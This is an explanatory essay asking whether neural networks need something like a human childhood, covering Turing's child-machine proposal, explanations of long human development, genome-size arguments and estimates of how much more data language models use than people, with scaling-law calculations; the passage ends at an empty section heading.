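# Do Neural Networks Need a Childhood? Developmental Time, the Order of Experience and the Path to General AI

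## What is the argument that AI would need something like a childhood?

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a network, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples, so nobody writes down the rules it follows. Chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained mostly on text. Children also learn from experience, but on a very different schedule. They take about twenty years to become capable adults, and they learn things in a rough order, with objects and faces before words, talking before reading, and arithmetic before algebra. Since the 1940s, people who think about artificial intelligence (AI) have wondered whether a machine would need something similar.

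The argument that it would runs as follows:

1. The only known general intelligence is the human kind, and it takes about twenty years of ordered experience to form.
2. Neural networks, like people, get their abilities from experience.
3. So a network with general intelligence would need something similar.

The first two steps are fairly safe. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) calls humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", and few would dispute that. But the third step doesn't follow, because we can't tell from a single example which of its features are essential and which are accidental. The argument also needs the premise that human childhood is long and ordered because learning requires it, not because of bodies, families and school timetables. Nearly all of the disagreement is about that premise.

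### What counts as general AI

General AI means a system that can do the cognitive work of a skilled adult across most fields. Some forecasters use stricter definitions and others use looser ones. This definition is close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who ask whether an AI can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this with the kinds of tests psychologists give people and score the results from 0% to 100%.

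*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions, rates that standard highly for naming its reference group precisely, but notes that it doesn't specify whether a system must act on its own or only perform well when prompted. The systems of 2024 and 2025 fell short under either reading. They did very well on knowledge but badly on some basic cognitive abilities, above all storing new long-term memories. Later models may have different strengths and weaknesses.

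*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human intelligence as the standard for AI. It denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful sense, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. But if intelligence is fast learning, a network that needs far more practice than a person fails by definition, however good its work is afterwards. Whether such a network qualifies is open to evidence only if intelligence is defined by finished skill. Even then the network would have to keep learning, because skilled adults pick up new things at work and remember them.

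### Turing's child machine

The idea comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In a 1947 lecture, he said that he would not think much of a computer that merely beat an average chess player, and that the real aim was a machine that could learn from experience. In his 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, he noted that a university graduate has had twenty years or more of contact with other people, much of it with teachers trying to change his behaviour. Turing thought it unfair to expect a machine fresh from the factory to compete with that. He also suggested that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", his term for a mass of simple units with largely random connections, which suitable training can organise.

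The full proposal followed in Turing (1950), which also introduced the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, about sixty people working for fifty years might write a program that could play the game well, if they never had to throw anything away. He wanted a quicker method. An adult mind, he observed, results from its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he suggested programming a child's mind and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and would therefore be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that the amount of work needed to educate it would be "much the same as for the human child".

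Turing offered the childhood as a shortcut, while the modern argument treats it as an obstacle. His estimate was also of work rather than years. In the same paper he noted that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. At that speed, twenty years would take just over a week. Turing didn't draw that conclusion (he treated the speed as a margin of safety), and it would be wrong with a human teacher, who can't talk a thousand times faster. Whether the years shrink depends a good deal on whether the experience comes from a live teacher or from a record that a machine can read at its own pace.

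Turing was flexible about what the experience had to contain. The machine might lack legs and perhaps eyes, but he cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, to show that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He could not decide whether to start with an abstract activity such as chess or with the ordinary teaching of a child, in which someone points at things and names them, so he wanted people to try both. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about a year later, again presented education as a practical necessity for getting a reasonably intelligent machine reasonably soon.

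*"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI*, an undated page on the website Humphrys Computing, states the modern worry plainly: "Maybe a machine needs a 20 year childhood too." The page lists this beside older complaints that AI lacked fast enough machines, big enough networks or enough data, and says that such complaints have largely proved right. That record supports the childhood argument less than it seems to, because money and engineering could fix a shortage of speed, size or data but could not supply twenty years of elapsed time if a machine really needed them.

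### How a network learns

To see what "experience" means for a network, take the smallest one possible. It reads "the cat" and must guess whether the next word is "sat" or "ran". It contains a single *weight*, an adjustable number *w*, and it gives "sat" the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).

A weight of 0 therefore means an even guess, and a larger weight means more confidence in "sat".

Suppose the training data hold four examples, three with "sat" and one with "ran". The *loss* measures how badly the network predicts. For each example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that came next. At w = 0 the average loss is 0.69. The *gradient* is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. Here it is p − 1 when the word is "sat" and p when the word is "ran", so the average over the four examples is −0.25. The minus sign means that raising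 the weight will lower the loss.

A *gradient step* is one update of the weights. It moves the weight against the slope by the gradient times a number called the *learning rate*. With a learning rate of 1, the weight goes from 0 to 0.25, the probability of "sat" rises from 50% to 56%, and the average loss drops to 0.64. More steps move the probability towards 75%, the share of "sat" in the data.

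Those four examples made up one *batch*, the set of examples that the computer processes together for one gradient step. Different chips can process different examples in a batch at the same time, because the calculation for one example doesn't depend on the results for the others. But the steps themselves have to run in sequence, because each one starts from the weight that the previous step produced.

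If the network instead sees the same four examples one at a time, with one step for each, their order changes the result. The network ends up giving "sat" 60% if "ran" comes last and 72% if "ran" comes first. Both orders use the same examples and the same number of steps, but the recent examples count for more. With the learning rate cut to 0.1, the two orders finish at 52.3% and 52.5%, though the network also learns much less. So order can affect even a network with one weight, and the size of the effect depends on the settings. A network this simple can't show whether order matters for anything as rich as language or mathematics.

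Large language models learn by the same kind of step, with billions of weights. They choose among many thousands of possible *tokens*, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Their training usually has several phases. In *pretraining*, the first and longest, the model predicts the next token in a very large body of text. *Mid-training* continues this for a shorter time on a smaller set of more valuable data, such as mathematics and code. In *reinforcement learning*, which comes next, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the update makes well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a training run.

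Turing explained in 1950 why a pupil would learn little from rewards and punishments alone. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child learning a poem by guessing the words and being hit for every wrong guess. Pretraining avoids this limit because every token in the text supplies a correct answer.

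### Four claims inside one argument

"Something similar to a childhood" could mean at least four things:

1. Amount: to reach the same skill, a network needs as much experience as a person, or more.
2. Elapsed time: a network needs a comparable number of years on the clock, from the start of its training to the end.
3. Order: a network needs its experience in a suitable sequence, presumably with easier things first.
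4. Early windows: a network must get certain input early, and later training can't make up for missing it.

People most easily confuse the first two claims. *"Not Enough Stuff" arguments in AI* describes a child as switched on for 15 hours a day, 365 days a year, for 20 years, or 109,500 hours in total, while a robot typically learns for very short periods. The same page mentions that robots might share what they learn, which no animal brains can do directly. A hundred robots, each active for 15 hours a day, would gather 109,500 hours in 73 days. Their hours might overlap too much to equal a full childhood, and someone would still have to merge what they learned. Even so, the example separates *experience time*, how long the data would take to live through or read at human speed, from *elapsed time*. The amount claim could be entirely true of these robots even if the elapsed-time claim is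 false.

The most forceful version of the elapsed-time claim comes from fiction. In Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), Ana, who has spent years raising a digital being, concludes that the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years to develop, because experience is "algorithmically incompressible". The novella isn't evidence about real networks, but it states the claim clearly enough to test. For Ana to be right, it would have to be impossible to record the experience and replay it faster, simulate it, or divide it among many copies.

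Order effects are also easy to confuse with early windows. The one-weight network has an order effect but no early window. Whatever its starting weight, enough further steps on the full batch bring it to the same 75%, so a bad sequence means some extra training but does no permanent damage. This recovery is not guaranteed in large networks, because training can settle them into many different arrangements of weights. The reverse case is also conceivable, where a network needs a particular input early but can receive everything else in any order.

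These four ideas often come with a fifth, about how machines should learn. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in International Business Times' *Artificial Intelligence Robots*, argued that systems as flexible as adults will have to learn the way babies and children do. Popular Science's *We should build a baby-brained artificial intelligence* praises how infants form guesses about the world and keep revising them, and suggests giving machines a childhood too. This claim about the method of learning may well be right, but a network could explore and revise its guesses like an infant and still finish learning within a week.

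### When a requirement becomes a bottleneck

Any of the four claims could be true and make no practical difference. A requirement is a bottleneck only if going without it limits what the system can do and nothing cheaper or faster can replace it. For example, a *curriculum*, a deliberate order of training examples, usually from easy to hard, might cut the cost of training by a fifth. But if a longer run on shuffled data reached the same skill, lacking a curriculum would not limit what the system could do.

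In his 1948 report, Turing saw little point in closely copying nerves in electrical circuits. He compared it to building cars that walk on legs when wheels already work. The comparison illustrates the second half of the test, since a car can do without the legs that an animal needs.

Needing a vast amount of experience is harmless while text, recordings and simulations can readily supply it. It would become an obstacle if the missing experience were of a kind that no records contain, such as the feel of running a ten-year project, and if neither better algorithms nor artificial data could replace it. Elapsed time would be an obstacle if learning required a long chain of steps that nobody can shorten, or experience that can only be gathered in real time. Order looks like the least serious of the four, because sorting data takes little effort once somebody knows the right sequence, though finding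 that sequence might take a lot of work.

How much it matters if a network misses an early window depends on whether development has to take a long time. A developer who finds that a network lacked some crucial early input can start again, which is a nuisance if training takes a month and a disaster if it takes twenty years.

Each new human adult takes another twenty years to raise, but a trained network is a file that can be copied at almost no cost. Even Ana grants that a company could take a snapshot of her digital child and duplicate it without limit. So if the elapsed-time claim is right, the world would have to wait for the first success but could have a million copies soon after. That first success would be hard to reach. Turing warned that the first attempt was unlikely to produce a good child machine, and that experimenters would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try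 another. If each upbringing took twenty years and each design depended on lessons from the one before, five designs would take a century.

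## Why does a human childhood take so long, and do the reasons apply to a machine?

A chimpanzee produces as much food as it eats by the age of about seven, while human children take until at least fifteen, even in foraging societies (Gopnik, 2020, *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*). Gopnik also notes that *Homo sapiens* seems to have matured more slowly than even the Neanderthals. Such a long childhood needs an explanation because adults have to feed and protect the young throughout it.

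Researchers have proposed several reasons why human childhood takes so long. Some are about the body, which a neural network doesn't have, but others are about learning and might apply to anything that learns.

### Feeding a growing brain

One explanation is that the brain uses energy that the body would need to grow. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) combined existing brain scans to estimate the brain's glucose use from birth to adulthood as a share of the energy the whole body uses at rest. The share was 52.5% for boys and 59.8% for girls at birth. It peaked in childhood at 66.3% and 65.0%, or a little over 43% of the body's daily energy needs. Children gained weight most slowly at the ages when the share was highest, and grew faster again as it fell. According to Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood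 Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), the share peaks at about age four, and a five-year-old's brain burns twice as much glucose as an adult's.

The two curves move in opposite directions, which fits the theory but doesn't prove it. If the theory is right, a child's growth has to wait because a small body can supply only so much energy per day. Developers face power limits too, but they can add chips and electricity and finish training sooner.

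Networks have plenty of energy by a baby's standards. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, estimate that a baby takes in 270,000 kilocalories in its first year, about what a 36-watt light bulb uses if left on all year. They estimate that training large networks takes thousands of times more.

### Skills that pay off late

Other researchers, including the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, link the long childhood to the skills that adult foragers need. Hunting and gathering take years to learn from other people, so adults have to support children for a long time before the children contribute much in return. Humans live some twenty years longer than chimpanzees, which gives them more time to make up for that support.

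A network might also need a lot of practice, but it can use what it learns far more widely than a person can. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, imagines a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training that person would make no sense, because the reading would take most of a lifetime and the person could still work on only one project at a time afterwards. An AI company can accept such inefficiency because it spreads the cost of one training run over billions of sessions. If this explanation is right, the length of childhood reflects how much learning is worthwhile in a single human life, rather than the minimum that the skills require.

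Childhood might also be long for reasons that have little to do with learning. Gopnik mentions that a big brain may simply take longer to grow, or that evolution may have favoured slower development for some other reason and produced a bigger brain as a result. Neither explanation would help a developer decide how long to train a network.

### Exploring before planning

Gopnik herself explains childhood as a protected time for exploring. Any learner has to choose between using what it knows and trying something that might be better. Her example is the choice between a reliable restaurant and a new one. Exact solutions to this problem are impractical in realistic settings, but good approximate solutions tend to explore first and then rely on what they have found. Early discoveries are worth more because there is more time left to use them.

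She compares childhood to *simulated annealing*, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. A method that accepts only improvements climbs the nearest hill and gets stuck at the top, even if there is a much higher hill further away. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change for the worse, with probability

e^(−d/T),

where *d* is how much worse the change makes things and *T* is the "temperature". When T is 2, the method accepts a loss of one point 61% of the time. When T is 0.2, it does so less than 1% of the time. The search starts hot, jumping all over the place, and cools until it makes only small improvements. In Gopnik's account, children are the hot phase, and parents make it affordable by supplying food and safety while the child tries things that mostly don't work.

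Some of her evidence comes from tasks on which young children beat adults. In one task, a machine lit up and played music when the right blocks were placed on it. Children and adults both began by assuming that single blocks set it off. When the evidence pointed to combinations instead, the children were much more likely to work this out and use the right ones. In another task, blocks brought rewards or losses depending on both their colour and their pattern. After a single loss on a black striped block, for example, adults tended to avoid every black block, so they never found out that the black spotted ones were fine. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule.

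Gopnik acknowledges that adults almost always do better on laboratory tasks and that these results are exceptions. Giron, Ciranka and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization*, tested the cooling idea directly on 281 people aged 5 to 55. Each person had 25 choices on a grid of 64 tiles, where neighbouring tiles gave similar rewards. Scores rose steadily with age. The youngest children kept turning over new tiles when they could have returned to good ones, yet the best tile they found was usually worse than the best that older players found.

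The results supported a different version of the cooling idea. Age affected how far people generalised from one tile to its neighbours, how strongly they favoured tiles they were unsure about, and how random their choices were. All three changed quickly in childhood and levelled off in adulthood. So the cooling may be a slowdown in how people adjust their whole learning strategy, and children seem to have the advantage mainly where adult experience is misleading.

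This explanation applies to machines better than the others so far, because it concerns search in general. It supports searching broadly first and narrowly later, but it doesn't set a length for either stage. Developers already do something similar when they lower the learning rate towards the end of training. A network in training also has a protected period, because nobody relies on it for useful work yet.

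Childhood is only one way to make room for exploration. Gopnik points out that honeybees divide the work between scouts and workers, and that human societies have scientists. A developer could similarly let a thousand copies of a network explore while one copy settles on what works. Chickens, by contrast, hatch with narrow but competent abilities and mature fast, which suits a predictable environment.

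### Infants as pretrained models

The traditional view is that babies are helpless because walking upright narrows the pelvis, so they must be born while their brains are still immature. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning in a neural network model* describes a feedback loop that the psychologists Piantadosi and Kidd added to this view. Early birth leaves room for a bigger brain, but such helpless babies need cleverer parents, who have still bigger brains. Cusack and colleagues offer another theory, which starts from machines.

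Cusack and colleagues dispute the premise that humans are born early in their brain development. They cite a comparison of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammal species, which found that the events happen in a similar order and with similar relative timing. On this shared timeline, human birth comes relatively late. Scans also show that newborns' brain wiring and patterns of activity already resemble an adult's in many ways. This evidence counts against the first step of Piantadosi and Kidd's loop, though human babies are still helpless.

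Their alternative is that infants are learning a *foundation model*. In machine learning, this means a large network that has learned general patterns by predicting parts of its own input, and that developers can then adapt to many tasks. Babies understand few words before about eight months and can't do much with their bodies, so names and rewards can't teach them much, but their senses give them plenty to learn from. They look helpless during this time because what they learn isn't yet connected to actions. Similarly, a network trained directly to make a simulated robot walk needs complete retraining to do anything else, but one that first watches without acting can adapt to many different movements.

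Cusack and colleagues note some difficulties themselves. Macaques have a shorter helpless period than humans, yet they seem to see the world much as humans do. And babies might be slow to move just because walking on two legs is hard to develop.

The theory uses the success of pretraining in machines to explain infants, so treating it as independent evidence that machines need an infancy would be circular. If it's correct, large language models have already had the equivalent of an infancy. The theory also covers only about the first year of life, which leaves most of childhood unexplained.

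### Sleep, one body and one stream of experience

Childhood takes twenty years partly because of limits on how a person can take in experience. Cusack and colleagues assume that a baby is awake for ten hours a day, and suggest that replay and dreaming during sleep may stop new experiences from overwriting older knowledge. A network may also need *replay*, which means training again on earlier material while learning new material. But a developer can mix the old examples into the same batch as the new ones, without pausing training.

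A person also has one body and so one stream of experience, which means they can't take a violin lesson and a chemistry class at the same time. This limit doesn't apply to networks, at least where recorded experience is good enough, because a single training batch can mix a page of chemistry, a poem and a legal contract.

### Does training correspond to a lifetime or to evolution?

A network usually starts from random weights, and there are good reasons to think that a newborn brain starts with much more, so a training run may not be a full counterpart to a childhood, as this report has treated it so far. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning, and that animals are born with highly structured brains, which let them learn very quickly. Turing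 suggested nearly the opposite, that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists examples of behaviour that seems to be built in: mice react to looming shapes, newly hatched turtles head for the sea, and human babies respond to face-like shapes in the womb.

Some people conclude that evolution was the human "pretraining". On this view, it's unfair to compare the text a network trains on with what one child hears, because the network has to learn in one run what people got from hundreds of millions of years of ancestors plus their own childhood. This would also undermine the childhood argument, because if human ability took hundreds of millions of years to form, twenty years is only part of the training time, and there's no reason to treat it as the natural length for a machine.

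The usual reply is that the genome is too small. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each one is a choice among four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is

3 billion × 2 bits = 6 billion bits ≈ 750 megabytes.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes, which is the size of the genome if each letter takes up a whole byte. The argument works with either figure. If frontier models have about 5 trillion weights, as the same essay guesses, they take up 5 terabytes at one byte per weight, nearly 7,000 times as much as the genome can hold. The gap is even larger for the brain, which has 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. Even if the genome did nothing except describe the brain, it would have one bit for every 17,000 or so connections.

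So parents can't pass on a separate setting for each connection, and most of the detailed "weights" in an adult brain must come from something other than inheritance. Much of what language models learn, such as algebra and Python, is also too recent for humans to have evolved inborn knowledge of it.

### What the genome can still pass on

A short description can produce a large structure, which weakens the size argument. The single instruction "connect each cell in this layer to the nearest cells in the next" could wire up a billion cells. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* treats the genome as a compressed version of the brain's wiring that loses detail. In this model, the animal learns in an inner loop, and evolution changes the starting point in an outer loop. A small genome favours simple circuits that an animal can reuse in new situations.

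There is room in 750 megabytes for at least four kinds of inheritance:

- an architecture, meaning which parts of the brain connect to which
- learning rules, which determine how a connection changes with use
- rewards, such as pain, hunger, curiosity and the pleasure of company
- a timetable for when each part of the brain matures and how long it stays easy to change

The Patel essay largely accepts this. It suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and a good definition of success, while the equivalent of training the weights still happens within one lifetime. It adds that inheritance can't fully explain why humans learn so efficiently, because educated people also pick up their next skill quickly. A programmer can learn a new language without a hundred professors, but a pretrained network still needs a great deal of expert material for each new skill.

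The size of the genome also doesn't measure how much trial and error went into it, just as a one-page recipe may have taken many attempts to get right. If evolution's 750 megabytes contain an exceptionally good design for a learner, AI developers may need a long time to find one that matches it. That would delay research rather than lengthen each network's upbringing, because once somebody found the design, every later network could start from it.

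Neither comparison is exact, but I think training is more like a lifetime than like evolution. The network learns from experience, as a child does, though it starts with less built in. Evolution is closer to what developers do when they try many designs over many runs and keep the ones that learn well.

### What children do that networks may not

Children learn most like networks when they absorb patterns from whatever reaches them, and least like them when they start doing things. In the October 2025 Conversations with Tyler interview *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, Gopnik describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the spoon on the side, picks the avocado up, turns it over, and eats almost none of it. She thinks this kind of play is more systematic than it looks, and that children use it to find out how the world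 works.

She thinks large models don't do this. She calls them a "cultural technology", like writing, print or libraries, which gives people access to what other people already know. Reasoning models haven't changed her mind, because she thinks they reproduce patterns of reasoning that people have written down. A John Templeton Foundation report of one of her talks quotes her calling four-year-olds "incredibly good" at thinking of something new and large models "terrible" at it. She still made this contrast in a July 2026 essay titled *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*.

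Her interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, disagreed. He pointed out that AI systems were already proving theorems and making small scientific discoveries that had not been on the internet before. He also said that if he wrote a new economics problem, the model would beat most human economists at it. Gopnik asked whether it would produce a new insight or only apply existing tools. That's a fair question, but most human economists would also struggle to produce a new insight. A library can't solve a problem that isn't in any of its books, so Cowen's examples, which came from the models of 2025, seem to me enough to refute the comparison with a library.

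They don't settle the point about experiments. Gopnik has said she would be persuaded by a system that explores the external world by itself and revises its conclusions because of what it finds. That wouldn't require twenty years, but the pace of real events could limit how fast the system learns some things. A machine studying how a seedling grows has to wait for it to grow, even if it plants many at once.

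## How much more data do networks use than people, and what explains the gap?

By adulthood, a person has heard and read perhaps 200 million words. Developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel puts the difference at close to a millionfold. He concludes that networks have very poor *sample efficiency*, meaning they need far more data than people to reach a given level of skill.

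### Counting the words

Patel assumes that a person takes in 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words in 18 years. Research on children gives somewhat lower numbers. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences* puts the input of a typical working-class American child at 6.5 million words a year, and *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* treats 5 million words as up to a year's input. At those rates, a person would hear 90 to 117 million words by 18. Reading could make up the difference, since an hour a day at 250 words a minute adds about 5.5 million words a year. So 200 million is reasonable for a keen reader but may be up to double the true figure for other people.

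Children also start talking long before they have heard that much. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* gives a figure of about 10 million tokens heard in the first two years. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank as saying that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words.

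The best figures for networks come from models whose developers publish them. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times Patel's figure for a person, and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion, 200,000 times his figure. A full millionfold gap would take 200 trillion tokens. These ratios are slightly too high because they treat a token as a word. According to *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025), a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 5 million words a year, a person would need over two million years to get through Llama 3.1's training text.

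### Counting sight and sound

Language is only part of what a child takes in. In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much data reaches the brain through the optic nerves in the first four years:

2 million nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1,150 terabytes.

He compared this with a text corpus of 10 trillion tokens, or about 20 terabytes at two bytes per token. By this count, a four-year-old has had 57 times as much data as the model.

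*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, corrects several of LeCun's numbers. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a nerve fibre carries about 10 bits per second, an eighth of what he assumed, and the two eyes see mostly the same things. With these corrections, a child receives about 300 terabytes by age 12. The essay compares this with a newer corpus of 40 trillion tokens, which at about 4 bits of information per token again comes to 20 terabytes. The child still receives 15 times more data. But if we count only words, the corpus is 400,000 times larger than the roughly 100 million words a 12-year-old has heard.

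These results differ so much because most of what we see is repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern.net, calls the raw bit rate meaningless and gives the example of someone sitting in a room staring at a computer screen. Patel estimates that all the sensory input a person receives before adulthood is worth only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the right number is 100 billion, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens has still had 150 times as much data as a person.

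People born blind are strong, though incomplete, evidence against the idea that human intelligence comes from a huge volume of visual data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the LessWrong essay, recalled (without checking) that vision makes up more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain. If so, the 300 terabytes would shrink to about 3 without vision, well below the 20 terabytes of text. But blind people are as intelligent as everyone else, and Byrnes says the same of people who are both deaf and blind.

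Patel, Byrnes and the Gwern.net essay all rely on evidence from deaf and blind people without citing a study. The Gwern.net essay adds that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, though their ability to solve new problems is often normal. The LessWrong essay suggests that the other senses might together supply as much data as vision, in which case a blind person would lose only half the total. Patel also argues that deaf people who sign manage with far fewer words than hearing people, but sign languages are full languages, so signed conversation should be included in the word count.

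Blind children still touch things, move around and deal with other people. The content of this experience might matter even if the amount doesn't. A child who hears "zebra" while someone points at a striped animal already knows what animals are and only has to attach a name. A network that learns from text alone has to work out what a zebra is from the words that tend to appear near "zebra". If that were the main problem, adding pictures and sound to the training data should help a great deal. According to the Gwern.net essay, adding them has been useful so far but hasn't much changed how fast models improve with more data.

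### Does breadth explain it?

Some of the extra data clearly goes into breadth. A language model learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, which no single person does. According to the Gwern.net essay, probably no one alive would come close to even a weak 2024 model on a quiz covering everything developers test models on.

Breadth of knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole gap in data between people and models. If it did, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to know as much as 75,000 people who had never heard or read the same things. Real people's knowledge overlaps a great deal, since nearly everyone learns the same everyday grammar, common sense and arithmetic.

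We can also remove the breadth by training a network on only as much text as one child hears. Frank says that training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 30 million words produces "a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". Newer networks learn much more grammar from the amount of text a child hears, but they still don't use language as a child does.

### Does size explain it?

The human brain has roughly 100 to 150 trillion connections. The LessWrong essay compares this with a rumoured 10 trillion weights for Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's largest models. Nobody knows whether one connection is worth one weight, but if it is, the brain would be up to 15 times bigger. Larger networks learn more from each example, so size could explain part of the gap.

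A formula from 2022 lets us estimate how much. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of language models, including one called Chinchilla, and fitted their final loss with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from too small a network, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants.

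The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when making the network slightly larger would gain exactly as much as the lost data would cost. In symbols, this is

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b,

so the size term equals b/a times the data term. Now suppose that the network becomes infinitely large. The size term vanishes, and we can cut the data from *D* to some smaller amount *d* until the data term has grown enough to bring the loss back to where it was:

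B/d^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/d = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the original exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this gives 1.82 to the power of 3.57, or about 8.5. The research group Epoch AI later corrected the fit and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give about 7. So even an infinitely large network would need at least about a seventh of the data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, an 8.5-fold cut leaves 1.8 trillion, about 9,000 times what a person gets. Patel uses the same calculation to argue that people must be on a different scaling curve.

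The calculation assumes that the developer split the budget in the best way for training, but many developers deliberately train a smaller network on more data because smaller networks are cheaper to run. For a network with a tenth of the best number of weights and ten times the data, the same algebra gives a 160- to 200-fold saving in data. Much of the data used to train such models makes up for their small size, so the total is a poor measure of how well networks can learn. Still, even a 200-fold saving would only reduce 15 trillion tokens to about 75 billion, which is several hundred times what a person receives.

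All of these numbers come from applying the formula far outside the range where anyone has tested it. In the formula, a bigger network always helps. But in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different sizes on the same 200 million tokens and found that one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, because it overfitted, or learned the particular training text too closely. When they changed the training settings to prevent this, size helped again, and the exponent for size was 1.02 instead of 0.34. Because the exponent changes this much with the settings, it is a poor guide to networks of unlimited size.

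Putting people on the curve is also a problem, because the formula describes loss, a measure of how well a network predicts the next token. Language models were already better at that than people by 2022, yet people can do many things that those models couldn't. So the loss doesn't measure whatever people learn so quickly.

### Getting more from the same data

Developers had little reason to use text sparingly while fresh text was plentiful, but that is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples. Researchers have started to measure how much more a network can learn from a fixed amount of text.

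The simplest method is to train on the same text several times. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, after which the gains shrink quickly. Repetition eventually does harm. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the loss on unseen text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the loss on the training text kept falling.

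*Regularisation*, a set of methods that discourage a network from memorising, delays this. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and found that their largest networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. They estimate that with this change and ever-larger networks, the 200 million tokens would give the same results as 2.29 times as much data under the standard method. Averaging the predictions of an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained networks, raised this to 5.17 times. Both figures are extrapolations to unlimited size, and the second also assumes an unlimited number of networks. The best ensemble they trained, five networks of 1.4 billion weights each, matched the standard method with 3.75 times as much data. Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, but they could train a single network to imitate eight others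 and keep 83% of the benefit.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, went further with 100 million tokens. Their method saves copies of a network at many points in its training, trains each new copy partly to match the previous one, and combines their predictions. With 960 passes in total, it did as well on unseen text as a basic training method with 12.9 times the data, and on three standard tests the average saving in data was 16-fold. Most of the 12.9-fold saving came from others' earlier ideas, since an ordinary ensemble with strong regularisation reached about 10. Several of the researchers work at Q Labs, which runs the benchmark they used.

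Smaller batches help too. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that the best batches for repeated data were much smaller than usual, probably because the noise in small batches makes memorising harder. Smaller batches and some other changes, such as cutting up the documents differently on each pass, together raised the useful number of passes from 8 to 32 for a network with 1.5 billion weights. But small batches mean more steps, which have to run in sequence. Min extrapolates that a network with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text would need 214 passes and 22.6 years to get close to its best result. She calls this illustrative, because it goes far beyond anything she tested.

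A network can also learn from computer-generated data. The LessWrong essay describes a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, who trained a model to write new documents related to the ones in its corpus and then added them to the training data. This improved question answering by up to about 60% as much as having 20 times more real text did. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on patterns from simple grid simulations, which contained no language. The network then learned from ordinary text about 1.5 times faster.

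These savings are real but small compared with a 75,000-fold gap. Kim and colleagues used 200 million tokens, which happens to be about what Patel thinks a person gets by adulthood. Their best method makes those tokens as useful as about a billion, but a language model trained on a billion tokens is far less capable than an educated adult. The savings also overlap, so multiplying them together, or by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula, would count some gains twice.

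Byrnes thinks repeated passes are irrelevant when comparing networks with people, because someone replaying a memory isn't taking in anything new. But the Gwern.net essay points out that children will watch the same video hundreds of times.

### Starting from nothing and adding one skill

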